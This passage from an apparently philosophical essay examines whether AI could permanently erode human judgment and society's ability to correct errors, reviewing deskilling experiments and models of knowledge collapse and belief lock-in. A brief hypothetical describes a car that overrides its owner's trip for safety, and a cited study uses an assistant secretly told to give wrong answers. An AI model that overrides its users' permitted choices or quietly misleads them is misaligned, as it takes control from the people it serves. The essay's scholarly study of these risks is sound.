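Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (2025), shows that judgments about existential risk depend heavily on what "we" are. Animalists hold that we are biological organisms, members of *Homo sapiens*, which would exclude any AI. Supporters of the psychological approach hold that we are minds or selves, so an artificial mind might in principle be one of us. The challenge is to define "us" broadly enough to include the successor species that Bostrom and Greaves allow for, but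 narrowly enough to exclude a dangerous AI.

The successor objection holds in some cases. If people altered themselves or merged with machines over many generations, and each generation could have stopped the process, the capacities would pass to their heirs and nobody would lose them. In the AI-run world, however, the people are still there, and they have lost their say in how they are governed, however wise the AI systems are. A colonised nation has likewise lost its self-government, even if its colonisers govern themselves well.

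KunYuan has not been consistent about who bears the loss. *AI-Related Human Existential Risk and the Civilizational Subject* (2026), a preprint, describes humanity in its abstract as both a species and a "civilizational subject", meaning a common world of language, knowledge, institutions and meaning that lasts across generations. AI systems might be able to carry on such a world without us. In the forum essay, only the embodied human species bears the risk, and civilisation provides the conditions in which people learn to judge and take responsibility. This second position answers the successor objection better, because living people have something to lose even if their civilisation flourishes under AI successors.

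### Loss or nostalgia

Individuals can outlive their capacities, as people with dementia do, and nations have lived under occupation without governing themselves. The claim that AI is destroying capacities is more controversial, because AI may only be changing how people use them.

Eisikovits observes that algorithms increasingly make everyday decisions that people used to make themselves, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch. He expects people to get worse at such judgments as they make fewer of them, a prediction that experiments can check. He adds that recommendation systems replace chance discoveries with prediction, and that chatbots may end the student essay, which teachers use to develop critical thinking.

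A sceptic may suspect that this argument is nostalgic. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king complains that the invention of writing will make people forgetful, and later generations made similar complaints about calculators and satellite navigation. Someone who lets an app choose their music may miss the pleasure of finding a record by accident, but this hardly stops them from shaping the future. The same is true of a student Krook cites who could no longer spell without autocorrect.

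KunYuan replies that earlier tools mostly carried out judgments people had already made. A person with a calculator knows what they want to work out and why, and a driver with satellite navigation has chosen the destination. A language model can define the problem, select the evidence, rank the options and supply the reasons before its user has formed any view. People who have given up mental arithmetic also know what they can no longer do and could relearn it, whereas people who have never framed a problem for themselves may not realise that anything is missing.

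The difference is one of degree. Search engines also rank evidence, and newspaper editors have always influenced which problems their readers think about. Much also depends on how people use AI. Someone who works out a position and then asks a chatbot for the best counterarguments has still framed the question themselves, and KunYuan accepts that AI can strengthen judgment when people use it this way.

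A more useful question may be whether people still control what the skill was for. Krook discusses driving and cites a study of insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. If everyone stopped driving, people would lose a skill that many of them enjoy, but regretting only that loss would be nostalgia, because they could still go wherever they liked.

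Krook then imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party on a rainy night because the roads are too dangerous. The owner has lost a decision as well as a skill. But governments already close roads in bad storms, and citizens who object can campaign to change the rules. The refusal becomes a loss of authorship only if nobody can change the car's rule.

### From many small losses to a permanent one

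Krook expects people to give up decisions one after another as AI improves, until it becomes "illogical" to decide for themselves and get worse results. This is hard to reconcile with his view that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy, because on that view the logical choice is to keep one's autonomy, however good the AI's advice.

His forecast is more plausible as a claim about habit. Streaming services already choose people's music, and he reports that the head of the dating app Bumble was exploring chatbots that would "date each other" to see whether their users were compatible. Each handover saves trouble and has little downside, and nobody ever decides how much to hand over in total. Krook also expects institutions to resist human decisions once AI makes better ones faster. KunYuan describes a similar drift, in which students, companies and governments each save time for good reasons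 and no one intends the overall result.

A drift of this kind might still be reversible. The argument needs a loss that lasts for good, and here the three versions differ considerably:

| | What people lose | Whether the loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Eisikovits | The ability to make everyday judgments, chance discoveries, critical thinking | He makes no such claim, and says that the species will survive with a poorer way of life |
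| Krook | Each person's control over their own life | He calls the decline "irrevocable", but later says that people may need a long time to relearn their skills |
| KunYuan | Judgment, responsibility, contact with reality, the making of meaning and influence over the future | The loss has not yet happened, but could become very hard to reverse |

KunYuan estimates a 40% chance that this process will be sliding towards an irreversible threshold by 2036, assuming neither extinction nor an open AI takeover happens first. KunYuan calls the figure a personal judgment and offers no data or model to support it.

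Sienicki and Sienicki divide the route to permanent disempowerment into three steps: AI systems receive authority over important matters, people's meaningful agency declines, and then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone is weak evidence of permanent disempowerment, because people may still have effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI systems they use and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Krook's examples from dating and music concern the first step and at most the beginning of the second.

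A loss across humanity is also harder to show than a loss in one country, because societies adopt AI at different speeds and some communities would probably refuse it altogether. If a few thousand people still reasoned for themselves, the skill would have survived. But humanity would still have lost authorship of its future if AI systems ran the rest of the world regardless of what those people thought.

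### When a loss is large enough to be existential

The word "existential" can hide a gap in the argument. Eisikovits says that the danger is existential in the philosophical sense and not the apocalyptic one, meaning that AI can change how people see themselves and what it is like to be human. A change can be existential in this sense without being permanent or even especially harmful, as becoming a parent is. His essay therefore does not establish that AI poses an existential risk as Bostrom and Ord use the term, and he considered fears of an AI catastrophe overblown. (He based this partly on the claim that AI could carry out only specific tasks, which is no longer true of the agents of 2026.)

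Sauchelli reports that Cappelen and colleagues, in a 2025 paper on AI risk, use "existential risk" to mean the risk that humanity does not survive, and count the loss of autonomy as a way of not surviving. This makes the loss an existential catastrophe by definition, but it gives no reason to think that losing autonomy is as bad as extinction.

A better reason builds on Bostrom's point that people may be confused about what is valuable and should keep the ability to change course. People who permanently lose this ability depend on their rulers being right. Unless the rulers are certain to be benevolent and wise, the loss also puts everything else people value at risk. This risk makes the loss much worse than losing authorship alone would be, and it makes the conclusion plausible for any AI rule that people are likely to face. If the rulers could never go wrong, people would have no mistakes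 to correct, and the argument would again rest on the value of authorship for its own sake, which we cannot measure from the zoo example.

Critics may still worry that the concept will expand until every social harm is existential, a reasonable concern given the broad terms in use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 experts, has a category called "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covers the delegation of key decisions to AI, which could leave people feeling disempowered or, at the extreme, "cognitively enfeebled". The category would include both someone who feels powerless at work and a species that can no longer think for itself.

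KunYuan anticipates the objection and proposes four thresholds, all of which a harm must pass before it counts as existential:

| Threshold | What it requires | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational capacities | Damage to judgment, responsibility, the making of meaning or the formation of the next generation | Job losses, the decline of a skill, upheaval in one industry |
| Spread across domains | Effects throughout education, science, law, government and culture | A problem in one company, school, country or product |
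| Near-irreversibility | Structural damage that is very difficult to repair | A decline that people notice and repair fairly quickly |
| Damage across generations | A general weakening of humanity's capacity to direct its future, which later generations inherit | Some people becoming lazy or losing some skills |

These conditions exclude most ordinary harms. Mass unemployment could be terrible without meeting the first condition. A country whose courts approved AI rulings without scrutiny would not meet the second as long as other countries could still show it a better way.

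The invention of writing is a harder case. Oral societies trained people to memorize long poems, family histories and laws, and literate societies mostly stopped doing this. The change affected every domain, lasted for generations and would be almost impossible to reverse. If memory is a foundational capacity, this loss comes uncomfortably close to meeting all four thresholds.

Yet writing was clearly not a catastrophe, because it gave people much more power to examine evidence and govern themselves than it took away. The thresholds therefore work only if they apply to the net effect on people's ability to understand and direct their common life. KunYuan's requirement of a general weakening across generations can be read this way, though the essay does not say so explicitly.

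The requirement of near-irreversibility is also too weak. If people stopped thinking for themselves for three centuries and then recovered, the damage could pass all four thresholds, but humanity might still have millions of good years ahead. By Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, this would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter standard, under which humanity must lose both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. The weakened skills that Eisikovits describes do not meet this standard, and neither do Krook's examples of outsourced choices, because the people in those examples could still take the decisions back.

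## Judgment: what it is and whether AI use erodes it

Judgment begins with framing a problem, as when a doctor suspects that a patient's tiredness comes from the heart and not from lack of sleep. She then weighs the evidence by comparing the test results with what the patient told her, chooses a treatment, and can later explain why. She needs knowledge to do this, but someone can know every medical guideline and still not see which one applies.

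A rough test of whether someone is judging, and not just making the final choice, is whether they would notice if the best option were missing. A patient choosing among three treatments in a leaflet starts to judge when he asks why surgery isn't listed.

### Practical wisdom as a habit

The oldest account of how people acquire judgment is Aristotle's. He called judgment *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which the philosophers Tsai and Ku describe as a capacity to make good practical judgments. In the account they discuss, wise people must know why they succeed, so living well by luck or by following instructions is not enough. Aristotle thought that people become wise through practice, much as they learn a craft. He observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the young can be excellent at geometry but not practically wise, because practical wisdom deals with particular situations and takes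 long experience.

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman draw on this account to argue that people would get worse at the judgments they hand over to algorithms, because they would lose the practice that taught them to weigh the particulars of a case. This would happen even if the algorithms were accurate and fairer than people. Eisikovits and Feldman also suspect that someone who stops weighing cases at work could become worse at it in private life.

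Tsai and Ku find the argument convincing. Yang replies in *Against Moral Deference* that AI systems capable of moral decisions could help people cultivate practical wisdom under the right accountability structure. The effect on judgment depends largely on what people do with the machine's answer. An official who only has to record a decision can copy the answer, but one who must defend the decision in public has a reason to examine the answer closely and gets extra practice by doing so.

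### A judge and a drafted opinion

KunYuan's example of a judge who signs a machine-written opinion shows where judgment can be lost. Suppose a tenant stops paying rent because the heating has failed, and the landlord asks the court to evict her. An AI system prepares the file.

| Stage | What the system does | What the judge does | Has the judge exercised judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Files the case as one of unpaid rent | Starts from that label | No. The judge never asks whether the landlord broke a duty to repair |
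| Finding the law | Picks six precedents out of several hundred | Reads the six | Only about those six, and not about which cases matter |
| Weighing | Ranks the precedents and drafts reasons in the landlord's favour | Reads the reasons and agrees | Partly, if the judge looks for the best argument against them |
| Concluding | Drafts an eviction order | Softens two sentences and signs | The judge has chosen to sign, but between only two options |
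| Answering for it | Nothing | Cannot tell the tenant's lawyer why the court ignored the cases on repairs | No |

The ruling may still be correct, and a judge who did all the work alone might have reached the same one. The court's records would look the same either way, because they show only the judge's formal participation. But if the system has put the case under the wrong heading, the judge is unlikely to discover the error after the first stage.

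The judge could recover most of this without giving up the system. The judge could read the tenant's statement before the draft, write down the question the court has to answer, ask the system for the strongest precedents against its own conclusion, and check a few that it left out. This might take an hour, which a judge with forty files on the desk may not have.

A judge might skip these steps for three reasons. An experienced judge may have lost the skill of building an opinion from scratch after years of reading drafts. A younger judge who trained after the system arrived may never have learned it. A third judge may have the skill but leave it unused because the draft looks good. Krook warns that people wrongly regard skills such as critical thinking as innate and immutable, but his warning covers only the first two judges. The third judge needs a reason to check the draft rather than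 more training.

### Losing a skill once held

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for detecting them in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

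According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 examinations after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

The results on two secondary measures were less clear. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but chance could explain the difference. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

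Zhou's main worry is that the study was observational, so the patients before and after may have differed. The share of women fell from 62% before to 55% after, but men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change alone should have raised the detection rate. Other differences could still explain the fall in detection. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, and doctors who hurry may miss more.

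Budzyń and his colleague Marcin Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that the drop occurred among most of the doctors and "points to a genuine change in behavior". Zhou notes, however, that there were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. The paper's conclusion, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, is only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

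If the drop is real, it may reflect a change in behaviour more than a loss of skill. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, but they may have got used to waiting for the system to point one out. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was helping them. Such a habit might disappear within weeks if the hospital switched the system off, but a comparison that ends after three months cannot show whether it would. Zhou describes the study as the first of its kind and calls for prospective trials.

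### Never acquiring the skill

Medical educators call it "never-skilling" when trainees don't develop a skill because they rely on AI from the start, according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026). The evidence on learners is stronger than the evidence on experts, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a Cohen's *d* of 0.74 (the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, gives the averages as 50% and 67%,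 a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

The largest gap was in debugging, the ability to find out why code fails. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. Results also varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| How programmers used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
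|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

These groups are very small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better scorers may just have been more curious. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which does little to encourage learning. The results of an earlier pilot with 20 people were in the same direction. In two other pilots, a quarter to a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

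In mathematics, Bastani and colleagues (2025) similarly found that high school students who practised with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but that a version designed to guide them through the work reduced the harm. This summary comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which also reports three new experiments with 1,222 adults in total.

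In the first experiment, participants solved twelve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then three more on their own. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, against 74% in the control group (*d* = 0.45), and skipped 20%, against 11%. But this comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants could pass that filter by copying the AI's answers.

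The second experiment corrected the flaw by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77% (*d* = 0.20), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. People who said they had used the AI mainly for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Again, participants chose how to use the AI.

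This result doesn't show that ten or fifteen minutes of AI use destroyed people's knowledge of fractions, because the control group had practised on a dozen problems while many in the AI group had practised on very few. Some of the AI group may also have lost patience when the help disappeared without warning.

Other studies found smaller effects or none. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 adults puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. Some could spend a few points to have an AI reveal the position of one object. After the AI was removed, all groups were equally accurate. Those who had been able to get help for the fewest points took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had AI, and there was weak evidence that they had improved less overall. The share of their time that people spent working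 on a puzzle before asking for help predicted their progress. How often they asked did not, once the researchers allowed for initial ability and independent effort.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes the trial with the most favourable result for AI. Students with a well-designed AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in a class built around active participation. The tutor made its students complete the steps of reasoning themselves. But the researchers tested them right after the lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much they could do on their own later.

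Evidence over longer periods is scarcer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI-style practice in their records. Stronger signs went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite international contests. The elite users may use AI to practise harder, or the contests, which ban AI, may filter out people who use it instead of practising themselves.

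### Accepting an answer without checking it

A person can keep a skill and still not use it. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

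In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried seven such puzzles, and two-thirds of them could consult an AI assistant. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the assistant to give the tempting wrong answer on randomly chosen puzzles. People without AI got 45.8% right. People with access got 71.0% right when the AI was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with access were also more confident than those without (77% against 65%), even though about half the AI's answers were wrong.

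When participants opened the chat and the AI was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the AI's influence. People may have opened the chat mostly when they were stuck, and more than half of the answers given without AI were also wrong, many of them presumably the same tempting answer. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, because it compares groups that Shaw and Nave formed at random. That is still a large fall, given that participants were free to ignore the assistant.

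The third experiment tested a remedy. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still accepted more than half. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious.

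All of this can happen without loss of skill. People who start checking within minutes, once they have a reason, still know how to check. Over time, though, the habit of not checking could cause the other two problems, since a judge who never questions a draft gets no practice at it.

### The calculator objection

Sceptics can reply that earlier tools also replaced skills and that societies adapted. Few people today can work out a square root by hand, and almost nobody thinks this has harmed human judgment. Many schools still teach children arithmetic before letting them use calculators, and engineers learn to recognise when a result is far too large. Perhaps people will treat AI in much the same way.

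The objection works well for colonoscopy. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and in 36.7% without it. If hospitals keep the system on all the time, patients may gain more from it than they lose through the doctors' weaker unaided performance, and finding adenomas by eye could go the way of mental arithmetic. (The gain is not certain. Zhou's own hospital found no benefit in a three-month trial, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look better in trials partly because it has made the doctors worse without it.)

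Losing a skill matters more when people need that skill to check the tool. A calculator almost never gives a wrong answer, so its user has little to check. An AI assistant sometimes writes faulty code, and the programmers who relied on one fell furthest behind the control group at finding faults. Shaw and Nave similarly distinguish "offloading" one well-defined task, such as a calculation, from surrender, in which a person also hands over the evaluation of the answer. Better AI would make errors rarer, but people would then get less practice at catching the ones that remain.

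Societies also can't adapt to problems that nobody notices. Shaw and Nave's participants improved when they learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Much work that calls for judgment offers no such feedback. The judge learns that the eviction was a mistake only if the tenant appeals. If the appeal judges use the same system, they may well read the same six precedents and so may not notice the mistake either.

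Still, the experiments give the sceptic some support. People who asked for hints or explanations did much better than those who asked for answers, and teachers and employers can encourage this habit. But it takes effort and often time. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the four programmers who handed everything to the AI finished fastest, and an employer who pays for finished code may never find out what the programmers failed to learn. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be even greater with AI agents, which do not require people to work out what to ask.

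The evidence also covers only part of judgment as defined here. In all these experiments the researchers set the problem, and participants didn't have to answer to another person for the result. Nearly all the problems had a known right answer. They involved fractions, puzzles and code, which are closer to the geometry that Aristotle thought the young could master than to the wisdom he thought they lacked. AI may weaken people's ability to decide what the problem is and to answer for the result more than it weakens their arithmetic, because they have even less chance to notice the loss, or it may free them to practise these abilities more.

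It is harder still to infer a loss across humanity from these studies. The experiments lasted about an hour, the colonoscopy comparison covered six months, and even the Codeforces records follow individual programmers, not a society over several generations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can observe learning only on a small scale, while large-scale data on everyday AI use do not record whether anyone learns. For now, every profession has members who trained without AI and can compare its work with their own, as the Polish doctors could after 28 years of practice. A profession in which everyone had trained with AI from the start would have no such members.

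## Reality-tracking: how a society could lose the ability to find and correct its errors

Suppose a common painkiller slightly raises the risk of heart failure, but every doctor believes it is safe. A hospital notices that too many of its patients are coming back. Researchers compare people who took the drug with people who did not, the national statistics office counts the deaths, a newspaper asks what the manufacturer knew, and a court orders the company to hand over its trial records. Doctors learn that they were wrong and stop prescribing the drug.

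Reality-tracking includes this ability to correct shared mistakes. It depends partly on individuals, since somebody has to notice the returning patients, but at least as much on institutions that collect evidence, publish it and make people respond to it. These institutions matter because they can correct mistakes that no one could have discovered alone.

Every society is wrong about many things, so being wrong does not mean that it has lost the ability to find and correct its errors. But suppose the hospital's software, the researchers' literature reviews, the newspaper's research tool and the court's expert all relied on one AI model, which had learned from old documents that the painkiller was safe. The doctors would believe the same thing as before and nobody would have lied, but each check would now repeat the original mistake, so people would be unlikely to discover it.

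Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, used the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the processes that produce and distribute reliable information. They held workshops on imaginary crises to see what might disrupt these processes. The threats they list include competition for attention, which rewards striking claims over true ones; closed communities that reject unwelcome information; and technologies that make it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy. GFMD's *Epistemic security*, a guide for organisations that support the media, distinguishes the quality of content from the stability of the system through which a society knows things. A forged video lowers the quality of content, but it damages the system only if people also lose the means of exposing forgeries.

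### Cheap answers and forgotten knowledge

Short summaries often leave out details such as rare side effects. Language models tend to reproduce what is common in their training text. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) simulated what might happen to a community that came to rely on these models because they were cheap.

In his model, the truth is a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose between drawing a sample from the whole curve, which is like reading a book, drawing a cheaper AI sample, which is like reading a two-paragraph summary, and doing nothing. In the standard version, AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, a little over half of the curve. The public's picture of the truth is a second curve, fitted to the latest 100 samples. Peterson measures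 the gap between the public curve p and the true curve q by the Hellinger distance,

H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √∫(√p(x) − √q(x))² dx,

which is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

People earn more the further their sample moves the public curve towards the truth. A sample that cuts the distance from 0.5 to 0.4 is worth 0.1. This gives the community some protection, because rare knowledge becomes more valuable as people neglect it. But people can judge its value only from earlier rounds, and they may be slow to adjust. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives, assumes that the public curve covers all knowledge, and searches only within it.

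After nine generations, the public curve was 0.09 from the truth if AI samples cost the same as full ones. The distance rose to 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and to 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper, more than four times the original gap. (Peterson gives this last ratio as 3.2, which does not fit his own distances.)

The change of generations matters most, because without it people lose only the knowledge that AI leaves out, and the loss does not grow. Peterson suggests that a "generation" could also be a layer of AI use, such as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on Wikipedia pages edited with AI. The process might then take months rather than centuries. In the simulations, the damage was small if AI left out only very rare knowledge (beyond two standard deviations), and smaller if people learned quickly what they were missing.

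Peterson calls the curve a metaphor, and his model leaves out an important benefit of AI, which is that people can use it to find rare information. A doctor, for example, can ask a chatbot specifically for unusual side effects and may find a case report that would have taken days to locate in a library. His evidence that language models favour common answers is also slight. He repeatedly asked two small models, far less capable than those people use in 2026, for lists of languages. They mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian.

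Still, the model shows one way narrower knowledge could make errors harder to find. Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse covers what people think is worth looking for as well as what they can find. A case report on the painkiller is no use if nobody sees a reason to search the archive that holds it.

Human writers can spread the same narrow answers. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of AI systems that look up documents they wrote themselves, gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article unaided. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article. Articles also become alike when journalists all copy Google's top results, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that similar output is not a problem in itself, but becomes one when a few models distribute most of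 what people read, because a few institutions, often private companies, then decide which knowledge spreads.

### Good advice and the decline of shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe how even excellent AI advice could reduce what people add to shared knowledge. A doctor who investigates a puzzling case learns about that patient and, as a by-product, a little about medicine. The doctor's reward comes from treating the patient, but the addition to medical knowledge benefits everyone. If an AI system can diagnose the patient, the doctor has less reason to investigate, and medical knowledge grows more slowly.

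The model has five main quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Precision of the general knowledge that people share | What medicine knows about diseases and drugs |
| e | Effort that each person puts into learning | Time a doctor spends investigating a case |
| I | Number of people who pool what they learn | Doctors who read the same journals |
| τ | Accuracy of the AI's advice about a particular case | How well the AI understands this patient |
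| ε | How strongly effort responds to its reward (its elasticity) | How readily doctors stop investigating when it pays less |

Good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of the case. The model assumes that knowledge of the case is worthless on its own, since a list of symptoms does not help a doctor who knows nothing about disease. In the basic version, AI supplies only knowledge of the case. General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

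1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²,

where λ is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort yields and Σ² is the speed at which the world changes. New diseases appear and old treatments stop working, so X shrinks if nobody adds to it.

People make more effort when X is higher, because investigating a case is more useful to someone who can interpret the findings, and less effort when τ is higher. A fall in shared knowledge therefore reduces the effort that would rebuild it. Whether knowledge then collapses depends on ε, the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward. When X is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², but the effort people make is proportional to X^(ε/2). A small stock of knowledge therefore dwindles to nothing if ε is above 4, because effort shrinks faster than the amount needed, and grows back if ε is below 4. When ε is 4, a 10% cut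 in the reward would reduce effort by about a third.

With ε above 4, a society keeps most of its general knowledge if it starts above a certain threshold and loses all of it if it starts below. More accurate AI raises the threshold, and beyond a critical accuracy every society loses all its general knowledge, however much it started with. With ε below 4, a society doesn't lose all its general knowledge, but more accurate AI still reduces it, towards zero as the accuracy approaches perfection. In both cases, people's long-run welfare may rise with the AI's accuracy at first, but it falls beyond some point.

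Acemoglu and colleagues consider several ways to prevent a collapse. Professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, make people's effort less responsive to incentives. Pooling knowledge among more people always helps, but when the pool is large, the AI accuracy that triggers a collapse rises only with the logarithm of the pool's size. Offsetting each equal gain in AI accuracy would therefore require multiplying the pool by the same factor. A regulator could also withhold the AI's advice until shared knowledge recovers, then deliberately blur it to cap its accuracy. Even a complete ban would fail if knowledge had already fallen below the level from which it can recover without AI.

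*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured the elasticity that the result depends on. It also calls blurring AI advice politically infeasible in most cases, because a country or company that blurred its AI would lose out to competitors. It adds that the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge is increasingly hard to believe. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for AI discoveries in an extension, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check. General knowledge then falls to a low level instead of zero, and the more AI discovers, the higher that level is. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats everyone in a generation as identical and has no overlap between generations, so it leaves out older people who pass on what they know and people who simply enjoy finding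 things out.

The critique accepts the model's central point, that people who stop investigating leave everyone else worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and on Wikipedia pages for which ChatGPT is a good substitute. This drop in activity is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than it looks, because most of the questions that moved to chatbots may already have been answered.

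People in a collapsed society would know very little and be aware of it, rather than confidently believing falsehoods. No one would gain enough from investigating to justify the effort.

### When people and models learn from each other

Language models learn from what people write and from the answers people prefer. People then learn from the models, and their changed opinions go into the training of later models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could lead a whole population to settle confidently on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly shift.

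The model has N participants (one AI and N − 1 people) who try to estimate the same number, such as the painkiller's true effect on the heart. In each round, people take new measurements, which are imprecise but right on average, and combine them with the AI's latest estimate. The AI forms its estimate by combining the people's estimates. It gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting an estimate as much as one's own.

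People in the model treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. They therefore count the same evidence twice. The AI learns from the result and passes it back, and they count it again. Each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this product is below 1, the effect of early mistakes fades and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the effect grows faster than new measurements can correct it. With 100 people and one AI, the product exceeds 1 when λ₁ and λ₂ are both slightly above 0.1. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model with a product of 0.9, the group's belief moved towards the truth, but at 1.1 every run ended at a false value.

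This model comes closer than the others to showing how people could lose the ability to correct errors. They keep collecting evidence that would lead them to the right answer if they considered only that evidence, but it no longer changes what they believe.

The threshold is easy to cross only if the AI gives a lot of weight to each user. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If an AI simply averaged the estimates of its 100 users, λ₁ would be 0.01 and the product would equal λ₂. The error would then take hold only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. They might do so on subjects where they have little evidence of their own, which for most people includes most of medicine and economics. Fact-checking would make the error less likely to take hold, as would AI systems that learn from something other than human opinion.

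Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in words. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play both 100 people, with opinions taken from an internet debating forum, and an expert authority that secretly based its opinions on the group's. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young, the group ended up near one extreme. But since one model played every part, the agreement may reflect the model's habits more than how people would behave. The topics were also mostly matters of opinion, and the simulation did not test whether new evidence could change the group's opinions.

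To look for the loop in real life, the researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over about a year through another website. They measured how closely related the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, GPT-4 users' messages became less varied over time, while GPT-3.5 users' messages became more varied. The trend in variety turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study, which would fit the hypothesis if the new versions had learned from recent users.

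Among the most active 1% of users, diversity fell on all six measures after updates, but chance could explain four of the results, including the one for the main measure (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues regard the evidence as preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. What people type into a chatbot also depends on what they use it for. Someone who starts using it to check the grammar of sermons may type more about religion without changing their beliefs.

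The design of AI systems could weaken such a loop. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI that pools people's beliefs. They found that training weights can be chosen to reliably improve learning if the AI updates slowly enough, but not if it updates too quickly. Separate systems trained on local or specialised data always improved learning, and replacing them with a single global system made people worse informed about at least one thing. In the painkiller example, this would be a reason for the hospital and the court's expert to use different AI models.

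### Persuasion with and without the truth

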